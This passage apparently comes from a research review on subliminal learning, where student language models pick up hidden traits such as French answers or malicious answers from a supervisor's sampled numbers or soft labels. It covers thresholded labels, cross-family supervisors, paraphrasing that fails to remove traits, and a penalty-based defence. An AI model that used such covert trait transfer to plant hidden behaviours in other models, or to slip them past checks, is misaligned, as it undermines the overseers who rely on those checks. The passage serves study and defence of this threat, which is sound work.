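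A student trained on sampled numbers began to answer in French only after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. It was given 50 times as many lists as the soft-label students, but its supervisor and training method also differed, so this ratio is not a reliable estimate of how much more data sampling requires.

None of these experiments cleanly tests thresholded labels, which would hide some traits completely. If a trait raises the probability of 7 from 0.50 to 0.60 and 7 was already the top answer, the label is 7 with or without the trait. But if there is only one alternative and the trait raises the probability of 7 from 0.48 to 0.52, the label changes to 7, so thresholding turns a small difference in probability into a different label. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* describes earlier work that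 traced much of the signal to a few positions where supervisors with different biases would predict different tokens.

Thresholding could strengthen the signal at those positions. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student responds to such signals mainly by learning a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activations that produces the trait.

The closest test of thresholding is the truncated loss with only one token kept. It trains the student on the supervisor's top answer, weighted by the supervisor's confidence. When the supervisor and student were both copies of Pythia-160M, this loss damaged the students' general language ability so badly that Tang and colleagues excluded all of those students.

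With sampled text, choosing a supervisor from a different model family gives more protection than sampling alone. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, a Nemotron model trained on text from the letter-counting Qwen supervisor scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between different models. The results for bears suggest that this protection may not extend to soft labels, at least when the labels include words related to the trait.

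Rewriting the text is less dependable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which students learned traits from faithfully paraphrased text, and even from text that contradicted those traits.

Liu and colleagues instead changed the student's training. They measured how far the student had moved towards a trait and added a penalty when it went beyond a set range. When the supervisor gave malicious answers, the penalty reduced the student's rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. They measured the movement by comparing prompts that express the trait with neutral ones, so the method works only for traits that someone has already thought to look for.
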